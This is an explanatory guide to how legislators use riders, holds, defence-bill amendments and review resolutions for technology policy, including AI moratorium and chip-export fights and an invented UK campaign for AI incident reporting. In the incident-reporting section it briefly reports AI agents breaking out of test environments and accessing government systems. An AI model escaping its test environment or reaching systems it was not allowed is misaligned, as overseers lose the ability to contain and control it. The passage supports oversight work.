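The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets its money from the agriculture spending bill. In 2015 the House Appropriations Committee added a rider to that bill to stop trials in which scientists would create or alter a human embryo with genetic changes that future generations could inherit. The rider became law that December, for fiscal year 2016.

A company that wants to test a treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and can start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to review these applications, the trials might have gone ahead by default. The rider therefore bars the FDA from acknowledging them and treats them as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

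Congress has renewed the embryo rider every year since, including in the agriculture spending law of November 2025, which covered the year to 30 September 2026. The rider has probably stayed in force since then, because Congress normally carries existing riders forward in temporary spending laws. Spending bills for fiscal year 2027 have run late, and the defence bill was still a committee draft on 15 November 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A new full-year agriculture law would have to repeat the rider to keep it in force.

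### Amending the annual defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy each year, though most of the money comes through the spending bills. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Members therefore try to attach proposals to it that could not pass alone.

An amendment has to survive four steps:

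1. **Committee:** the armed services committee in each chamber writes and amends its own version. The House committee finished its fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June 2026, after arguments over the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).
2. **Floor:** House members submit their amendments to the Rules Committee, which typically gets more than a thousand and allows a few hundred. In the Senate, the bill's managers combine agreed proposals into one manager's amendment, because separate votes usually need every senator's consent.
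3. **Negotiation:** the leaders of the two armed services committees settle a single text in private. If a provision falls under another committee, they normally seek approval from that committee's leaders too.
4. **Final vote:** each chamber accepts or rejects the whole text.

A provision that passes one chamber can still be removed when the House and Senate negotiate the final bill. In June 2018 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have stopped American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken US sanctions. The Trump administration had agreed earlier that month to lift its own ban on such sales. After the White House objected to the Senate's provision, negotiators removed it. They kept a separate provision that bans federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment, and that ban is still law.

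### Holds and the 60-vote threshold

Once a senator places a hold on a bill, the majority leader can't take it up by unanimous consent. To go ahead anyway, the leader has to file a motion to end debate, wait two days, win 60 votes and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. The leader may then have to repeat the process for the bill itself.

That takes too long for most minor bills, so a hold often kills them. A major bill can still pass if 60 senators support it, but the hold delays it. House members have no equivalent power. One member can also block a unanimous consent request there, but House leaders can use the Rules Committee to bring up the bill by majority vote.

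#### The PROTECT IP Act

The PROTECT IP Act of 2011 would have let the US government and copyright owners seek court orders against foreign websites that sold or shared pirated material. Search engines and payment companies would have had to stop dealing with these sites, and internet providers would have had to block them. Film and music companies supported the bill. Internet companies and engineers warned that it would lead to censorship and weaken security.

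The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 May 2011, and Wyden announced a hold the same day. He could not defeat the bill alone, since it eventually had about 40 sponsors from both parties. The majority leader, Harry Reid, waited until December to start overriding the hold, and scheduled a vote for 24 January 2012.

By then opponents had organised. On 18 January Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day and Google collected millions of signatures on a petition. Several senators withdrew their support, and on 20 January Reid postponed the vote. The Senate never took the bill up again, and a similar House bill collapsed at the same time.

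The protest explains the bill's defeat better than the hold does. But the protest came almost eight months after the committee vote, and without the hold the Senate might have passed the bill during that time.

#### Holds on nominees

A senator can also hold up a nominee to get something from the executive. Holds have become less effective since 2013, when the Senate began letting a simple majority end debate on most nominations. In autumn 2025 Republicans went further and allowed a single vote to confirm a large group of lower-level nominees.

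An administration can also put up with the delay. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, blocked more than 400 military promotions in 2023 because the Pentagon paid travel costs for troops seeking abortions. He lifted nearly all his holds that December, and the Pentagon kept its policy.

### Cancelling an agency's rule

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to Congress. Any member can then propose a joint resolution to cancel a rule, normally within 60 days, not counting long breaks. In the Senate, 30 members can force the resolution out of committee after 20 days, debate is limited to ten hours, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. These rules prevent a hold or filibuster from stopping the resolution. If it becomes law, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it.

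Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules. The Congressional Review Act therefore works best just after a change of president, when the new Congress can still reject rules from the old administration's last months. Congress had cancelled only one rule this way before 2017.

In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required internet providers to get customers' permission before using or sharing their browsing histories. The Senate voted 50 to 48 to cancel the rules on 23 March 2017, the House followed on 28 March by 215 to 205, and Trump signed the resolution on 3 April. The resolution also made it harder for a later FCC to restore the protection.

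The Congressional Review Act gives House members much less help than it gives senators. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the FCC's repeal of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. House leaders refused to hold a vote. Supporters tried to force one with a discharge petition but fell short of the 218 signatures they needed, and the resolution died.

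### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, proposed an amendment to remove it, but the committee approved the text, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by one vote.

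Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, each provision of such a bill must affect spending or revenue in more than an incidental way. Because a ban on state laws does not obviously do so, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that his text held $42 billion of those grants "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025).

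Manufacturers and retailers wanted the moratorium because they feared having to follow 50 different sets of rules, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* shows. But many state politicians opposed it, including Republicans. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, Cruz's home state, called it "federal overreach" (Texas Tribune, 2025).

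#### How a few senators removed it

Reconciliation made the moratorium easier to pass but harder to keep in the bill. Senators can keep proposing amendments to a reconciliation bill after debate ends, so Republican leaders could not avoid a vote on removing the moratorium. Removal took 51 votes, so the 47 Democrats and allied independents needed only four of the 53 Republicans to join them.

Fox News reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin worked together to oppose the proposal. Susan Collins of Maine also opposed it. Blackburn had a local reason, since Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

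On 29 June Cruz offered Blackburn a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and images. She accepted, then changed her mind the next day. She argued that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", according to the Center for American Progress. She and Cantwell then proposed removing the whole provision.

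The Senate voted 99 to 1 early on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters had no reason to vote for it once they knew they would lose. Before Blackburn changed her mind, the result had depended on a handful of Republicans whose votes Cruz could not replace. State officials and child-safety groups helped by giving those senators reasons and political cover to oppose the moratorium.

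#### Trying again through the defence bill

That September Cruz said the moratorium was "not at all dead" (Whitford, 2025). By 17 November House Republican leaders were considering using the defence bill to pass it (Alvarez, 2025). Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the next day. The US Chamber of Commerce also backed a moratorium, and S&P Global (2025) cited a technology trade association's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035.

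The defence bill would have guaranteed the moratorium a vote as part of a popular package, but unlike a reconciliation bill, it could be filibustered. Supporters would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside their party. Negotiators left the moratorium out of the final text in December.

#### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after the defence bill's final text appeared. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money left over after networks are built, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Senate had removed a similar condition from the budget bill five months earlier.

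The order does not itself cancel any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains. Members cannot use the Congressional Review Act against the order, because the Act covers agency rules, not presidential orders.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

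Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, but the governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it once.

Elsewhere the order did not stop new laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that by June states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before, on subjects such as children's use of chatbots and catastrophic risks.

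#### A bargain in Congress

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law that took a different approach. For three years, it would override only state laws that specifically regulated AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, developers would face federal safety rules.

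In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued that overriding state laws would require support from both parties.

The two sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a revision under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules.

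Neither Congress nor the president has enacted a general ban on state AI laws, despite four attempts in 18 months. The outcome of the Senate's July 2025 vote therefore still stands, although the executive is still using lawsuits and grants to discourage states from regulating AI. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a general ban less likely.

### Chip controls in two defence bills

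Export controls on AI chips failed in the 2025 defence bill and nearly succeeded in 2026. Both times, members of Congress wanted stricter limits on sales to China than the president did.

#### The GAIN AI Act, 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's defence bill, which passed by 77 to 20 on 9 October 2025. MacKenzie noted in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was then developing a more powerful chip for the Chinese market.

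Negotiators dropped the provision from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. They kept a separate measure to restrict American investment in Chinese technology (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins*, 2025).

#### Three bills in 2026

The administration then moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act. He wanted Congress to review chip sales to adversaries the way it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

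Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version in spring 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. Mast's committee approved it and two related bills with support from both parties. Faisal describes the versions that negotiators were considering in December:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
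- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad, to catch smuggling.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by companies in allied countries, whose governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

By mid-July all three were in the manager's amendment to the Senate defence bill. The sponsors had already cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months as a concession, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). But Democrats voted against starting debate on the bill because of the Iran war and its cost. Starting debate required 60 votes, so their opposition delayed a chip ban that many of them supported. By October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper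 and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The sponsors also needed the support of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders in both chambers had already agreed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

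#### What the bills would change

The Blackwell ban would write Trump's existing policy into law. Its main effect would be to stop him from changing it for 18 months, for example in a trade deal with China's president, Xi Jinping. Senate Democrats had pressed him on chip controls when the two leaders met in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

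Congress's power to block other licences may be weaker than it looks. It has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, because a president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Trump vetoed three that would have blocked sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Advance notice would still give members time to object publicly and negotiate.

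The measures may already be influencing Nvidia. On 30 November it announced that some foreign data-centre customers would have to install software that can track its chips for government audits. Nvidia appears to have acted in anticipation of the Chip Security Act, though it also faced questions about smuggling, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators days later.

The sponsors did better in 2026 partly because they had won over the relevant committee chairs and agreed to soften the bills. An earlier version of the MATCH Act, for example, would have banned companies from servicing restricted equipment in China, but the revised version allowed it with American permission. The H200 decision probably helped too, because it showed members how quickly the president could relax controls that existed only as policy.

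### Do riders make policy without debate?

Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued against putting the chip controls in the defence bill, partly because they might harm the American chip industry. Critics of riders in general object that, to pay troops or keep the government open, members have to accept a provision they may not have read. After the House passed a bill containing the AI moratorium, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill.

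The embryo rider fits the criticism best. Its wording also covers mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg to prevent a child from inheriting a serious disease. British MPs debated the technique and approved it by 382 to 128 on a free vote in February 2015, and doctors in Britain had reported eight births by July 2025. Congress effectively banned it in December 2015 through a spending law of about 2,000 pages, without a separate floor vote in either chamber.

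Annual renewal is meant as a safeguard, because members can reconsider a rider every year. They did so in 2019, when a House subcommittee left out the embryo rider and the full committee discussed it and put it back. But a rider that returns every year has much the same effect as a permanent law, and scientists and patients cannot easily find a time when Congress will discuss it.

The criticism is weaker for the chip controls. A House committee had examined and voted on all three bills, companies had months to lobby against them, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive in public. Using the defence bill helps the measures avoid the Senate's crowded timetable. Still, the final changes took place in private, and most members will only be able to accept or reject the whole package.

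The executive branch also makes technology policy without debate. The Pentagon started Total Information Awareness without asking Congress to approve the idea, and the riders forced it to explain the programme. A spending limit is easier to defend when it pauses a programme until the executive branch reports to Congress, as Wyden's first one did, than when it settles a scientific or ethical question for years.

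### Why blocking is easier than creating

A new federal programme usually needs one law to authorise it and another to fund it, and Congress has to pass the funding law again every year. Opponents can stop the programme in a committee, on the House floor, with a Senate filibuster or with a presidential veto. A member who wants to block a proposal needs to win at only one of those points, and if Congress does nothing, the existing law stays in place.

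AI legislation has struggled in Congress in 2026. In late September, with the midterm elections approaching, the only AI measure that could plausibly pass first was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Blocking a new executive policy is harder when the executive already has the money and legal power to carry it out. Opponents then have to pass a law, which is why they use bills that must pass. A president who dislikes a rider attached to a spending bill has to veto the whole bill and risk a government shutdown. An agency can obey a rider that blocks a programme by doing nothing, whereas to run a new programme it has to hire staff, write rules and sign contracts.

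The executive may also refuse to spend what Congress provides. In August 2025 Trump announced that he would not spend $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while a lawsuit continued.

Congress has also left one of its own offices without money. The Office of Technology Assessment advised members on science and technology from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to reopen it, but the Senate did not agree. The office still has no funding, although the law that created it remains in force.

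## Choosing an instrument and planning a campaign

A member who wants to change technology policy usually needs several instruments, because the quick ones mainly produce information and changing the law is slow. The estimates of staff effort in this section are rough and assume a small office.

| Instrument | Who can use it | Time needed | Staff effort | What it can compel | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
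| Written question | Any MP, peer or MEP | A few days to six weeks | Hours | A reply, but not a useful one | A fact, or the existing policy restated |
| Letter to an agency or company | Any member | Weeks or months | Days | Nothing | A partial answer |
| Debate | An MP or peer who gets a slot | Weeks or months | Days | A minister's reply in person | Existing policy restated, sometimes a small promise |
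| Cross-party group or joint letter | Any member with willing colleagues | Months | Heavy, unless outsiders help | Nothing | Publicity and allies |
| Committee inquiry | Committee members, especially the chair | Five weeks to more than a year | Heavy, but committee staff do most of it | Some witnesses and documents | Ministers accept some recommendations, often small ones |
| Member's own bill | Any MP, peer or member of Congress | A session or longer | Weeks | Nothing unless it passes | The bill lapses |
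| Amendment to a UK government bill | Any MP or peer | Eight months to more than a year | Weeks | A legal duty, if both Houses agree | An explanation, sometimes a government version |
| Motion against UK regulations | Any MP or peer | About 40 days | Days | Rejection of the whole text | Defeat |
| Amendment to an EU law | Any MEP, but mainly rapporteurs and shadows | Eight months to three years | Weeks or months | A legal duty, if the Council agrees | A compromise replaces it |
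| Veto of a Commission delegated act | A majority of all MEPs | Three to six months | Heavy | Rejection of the whole act | Too few votes |
| Spending rider | Mainly members of the appropriations committees | One budget cycle | Weeks | An end to spending on a named activity | A pause that needs yearly renewal |
| US defence bill amendment | Any member, if leaders allow it | Most of a year | Weeks or months | A legal duty | Negotiators drop or soften it |
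| Hold | Any senator | Immediate | Hours, then constant pressure | Delay | Bargaining |
| Resolution against a US agency rule | Any member, with a majority in both chambers | About 60 working days to propose it | Days | Cancellation of the rule | Failure, except after a change of president |

### Four questions that decide the choice

If a suitable bill is already going through Parliament, amending it is nearly always a better use of time than writing a new one. The bill's stage matters as much as its subject, because it is too late to raise something new during ping-pong, when the two Houses settle their remaining disagreements over the text. If there is no suitable bill, a member can gather evidence and prepare a draft while waiting for one.

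**Does the executive need a vote?** Legislators have the most bargaining power when the executive needs a vote by a certain date, as it did on the EU's digital omnibus. If it needs no vote, as with a contract or a voluntary agreement, British legislators have to rely on disclosure and publicity, while members of Congress can also try to cut off funding.

The choice of instrument depends partly on whether a member wants to stop something or start it. Riders, holds and vetoes can only block. A member who wants to create an inspection service or require companies to report needs a law that sets out who must act and an organisation with enough staff to enforce it.

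**Is the executive's own party divided?** An organiser in the Commons should count the government MPs who will sign an amendment, because many more may agree in private but vote with their whips. If hardly any will sign, peers may still win a deadline or a report, but ministers are unlikely to abandon a central policy. In a closely divided chamber, a few rebels can be enough, as in the US Senate on the AI moratorium.

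### An invented example: reporting serious AI incidents

In this invented example, a crossbench peer wants developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to the government. The peer, the bill and everything dated 2027 or later are fictional, but the evidence and the past votes are real.

Ministers already accept part of the peer's case. The Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) to look at near-miss reporting. The next month, Andy Burnham said developers should "report incidents rapidly", according to the transcript published by Byrne.

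The cyber security bill would have been the natural place for a reporting duty, but by then it had reached ping-pong, the stage when the two Houses settle their remaining disagreements over amendments. Its AI clause applies to developers through their customers, so it might not cover a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test. The peer therefore waits for the next session, when ministers introduce a fictional Digital Security Bill in the Commons.

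| When | Stage | What the peer does |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2027 | Ministers announce and introduce the bill | Asks questions and checks the bill's scope with the clerks |
| July to October | Commons | Gathers evidence; asks a friendly MP to propose the clause and get the minister's objections on record |
| November | Lords second reading | Explains the problem and recruits co-sponsors |
| December | Lords committee | Debates the amendment, withdraws it and negotiates |
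| January 2028 | Lords report | Calls a vote if the talks have failed |
| February and March | Ping-pong | Accepts the agreed minimum or insists |

The timetable is optimistic, because the real cyber bill took seven months to get through the Commons and ministers had to carry it over into a second session, according to the dates on UK Parliament's page for the bill.

#### Questions and evidence

The peer starts with three written questions:

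- How many serious incidents did AI developers report to the AI Security Institute in 2026, and how long after discovering them?
- Which developers have agreed in writing to report such incidents?
- On what date will ministers publish draft regulations under the cyber security law's AI clause, and will they cover incidents during a developer's own tests?

Peers address questions to the government as a whole, so this peer, unlike an MP, doesn't have to work out which department is responsible. Narayan answers for AI from the Cabinet Office, but the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre are also helping to plan the response to incidents involving AI agents. Lord Vallance is worth lobbying because he chairs an AI taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister.

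The peer then needs evidence that incidents happen, that reporting would help and that companies could manage it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. It also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence, followed by representatives of four leading companies. The peer could ask those former employees what their companies had kept from the government.

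Experts generally support incident reporting. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists on 27 safety measures. Incident reporting and security information sharing, which the survey treated as one measure, was among the three with the most support. More than 60 per cent agreed with it in each of four areas of risk. The survey measured expert opinion, so it doesn't prove that reporting prevents harm.

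The peer can show that companies could cope by pointing to rules they already follow. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to report critical safety incidents. Companies could still reasonably object to filling in a third set of forms, so the peer should ask for much the same information as the EU and California do.

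#### The amendment in plain words

1. A developer of one of the most capable AI models must notify the government within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, and send a full account within 15 days.
2. An incident is serious if a model causes deaths, major disruption to essential services or a loss of human control, or would probably have done so if nobody had intervened. Theft of a model also counts.
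3. The duty covers models in testing as well as those on sale.
4. Ministers must make regulations within 12 months that define which models count, name a regulator and set fines.
5. Employees can report an incident in confidence.
6. Each year the government must tell Parliament what it has learned, without revealing details that would help an attacker.

The peer can check the draft against *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It identifies seven choices: the policy's goal, who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether harm must already have happened, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. Deciding who reports to whom is awkward in Britain because the AI Security Institute has the expertise but is not a regulator. Ministers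 would have to give another body the job of imposing fines.

The treatment of near misses will probably cause the most argument. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesperson, proposed that reports under the cyber bill should say whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if someone had prevented the harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). But Baroness Neville-Jones, also a Conservative, proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to remove data-centre incidents that only "could have had" a significant impact. The invented amendment might satisfy both because it covers only near misses that would probably have caused serious harm. Business Quarter reports that the cyber bill covers some significant incidents that have not disrupted a service, so ministers already accept part of the principle.

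#### Allies and votes

The peer should look first for a co-sponsor from each main party. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI law in September 2026, is a good place to start because its six peers are two Conservatives, two Labour members, a Liberal Democrat and a crossbencher. Byrne's committee in the Commons has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its members have already examined the subject, and one of them could propose the clause in the Commons.

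A sensible target in the Lords is 220 votes. The government's side got between 141 and 165 votes in four defeats between January and April 2026. That April, the side that defeated a Liberal Democrat amendment on children's social media got 181. Even if ministers matched that total and won over all 30 members added to the House since the earlier count, they would have 211.

About 135 of the 220 votes could come from Conservatives and 85 from other peers. In two of those government defeats, Conservatives cast 170 and 144 votes, and other peers cast 91 and 81. The Liberal Democrat amendment, which lacked Conservative support, got only 91 votes. The peer therefore needs to persuade the Conservative front bench before calling a vote.

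In the Commons, 84 Labour MPs would have to switch sides if everyone voted and the opposition was united. Attendance can change that number a lot. On 24 November 2026 MPs rejected a Conservative-backed change to the cyber bill by 278 to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Reversing that result would have taken 93 switches, or 58 if the 71 Liberal Democrats, none of whom voted, had all supported the change. But more than 100 Labour MPs didn't vote either, and the whips could have called them in for a closer contest, so 84 is the safer number to plan for. Ministers may offer a concession well before the peer's allies reach that number.

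#### The least acceptable concession

The peer should accept nothing weaker than a legal duty on ministers to make, within 12 months, reporting regulations that cover models in testing as well as released ones. The peer can negotiate on the 24-hour deadline, the level of fines and the annual report to Parliament.

Another review would add little, because ministers said in October 2026 that they were already looking at the subject. A power that ministers "may" use would not be enough either, because they could choose not to use it. The peer might still have to settle for less, as Baroness Kidron did on copyright. But if the co-sponsors agree before the first vote on the minimum they will accept, a minister will find it harder to divide them with a weaker offer.

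### The same aim in Washington and Brussels

A US senator would probably try the annual defence bill, since a rider can't require companies to report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a suitable model. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", and then report any event that weakened a claim in it. This avoids a fixed list of incidents, which could quickly go out of date, but a company that made only vague claims might have little to report. An agency would therefore need the power to reject a poor case.

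The senator would need to win over the chairs of the armed services committees and of any other committee responsible for the subject, ideally before the first drafts of the bill in summer 2027. One fallback would be to require reports only from companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. A weaker fallback is the voluntary national reporting hub that *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) urged Congress to set up. The senator would also have to decide whether a federal duty should replace California's or add to it, and that choice could divide supporters.

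The AI Act already contains the reporting duty the peer wants, so an MEP's task is to find out whether developers obey it. The MEP could use a priority question to ask the Commission how many reports it has received since August 2025, how many arrived late and what action followed. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the MEP could ask for a committee hearing, press for more enforcement staff in the EU budget or propose a clearer definition the next time the Act is open for amendment.

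### How these campaigns fail

- **The amendment is outside the bill's scope.** An early sign is that the clerks can't connect the amendment to any existing clause. A minister's description of the bill can also be a warning. At the cyber bill's second reading, a minister called its scope "tight" and limited to essential services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. That described government policy, and clerks still have to judge whether a particular amendment is in order.
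- **The definition catches the wrong systems.** The sponsor can test a draft by giving two engineers the same ten past incidents and asking which ones a developer would have to report. If they disagree about several, companies will too. Another warning is a worried letter from a university or small firm that the sponsor never meant to include.
- **Ministers promise a review with no date.** "In due course" is an obvious sign, but a clear promise can also weaken later. In February 2026 a minister answered "Yes" when Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise secret directions under the cyber bill. Nine days later the minister sent a letter that, Spencer complained, said "something slightly different" (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)). A sponsor can ask for wording like that of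 a new clause proposed in June, which would have required ministers to publish a review and lay it before Parliament within six months of the bill's passing, according to Westminster Brief.
- **The coalition can't agree on a fallback.** The sponsor should ask each ally separately what they would settle for. If one wants a ban and another would accept an annual report, a minister can win over the second and leave the first without enough votes.
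- **Ministers never use the power.** The sign is that nobody in government can name the officials, budget or consultation date for it. The bill's impact assessment and the memorandum justifying its powers may show whether the department has planned to use them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) found that the capacity to respond to AI incidents often existed only on paper, and that enforcement was largely absent.

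### Where to get technical help

British members can get free, impartial research from the Commons and Lords libraries. Both publish briefings on major bills before second reading, and the Commons Library usually updates its briefing after committee stage. The Lords Library published its briefing on the cyber bill three weeks before peers first debated the bill. Library staff also answer individual members' questions in confidence, so a member can check a weak argument before using it in public.

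The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both Houses. Its staff interview researchers, companies and officials, and ask outside experts to review its short briefings before publication. POST is a good source on what a technology can do and where experts disagree, but it doesn't recommend policies or draft amendments. A full briefing can take months, so a member with a vote next week should ask whether POST has already covered the subject or can suggest a specialist.

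Members can get help with wording from the clerks and can also draw on the work of committees. Lord Clement-Jones based one of his amendments to the cyber bill on a report by the Lords Delegated Powers Committee, according to his explanatory note published by UK Parliament. The Commons committee on the same bill published about 40 written submissions, including some from Microsoft, National Grid and several security specialists. A sponsor can read submissions like these to find practical objections before a minister raises them.

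Members of Congress have more help with drafting. Each chamber has an Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers will turn any member's idea into a bill. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions confidentially, and the Government Accountability Office has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. MEPs can ask the European Parliamentary Research Service for tailored research, and a panel of MEPs commissions longer studies of new technologies.

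Outside experts can often respond faster, but many work for companies or campaigns with an interest in the result. A member with little technical knowledge should show the draft to two experts on opposite sides and ask each for a case in which it would fail.
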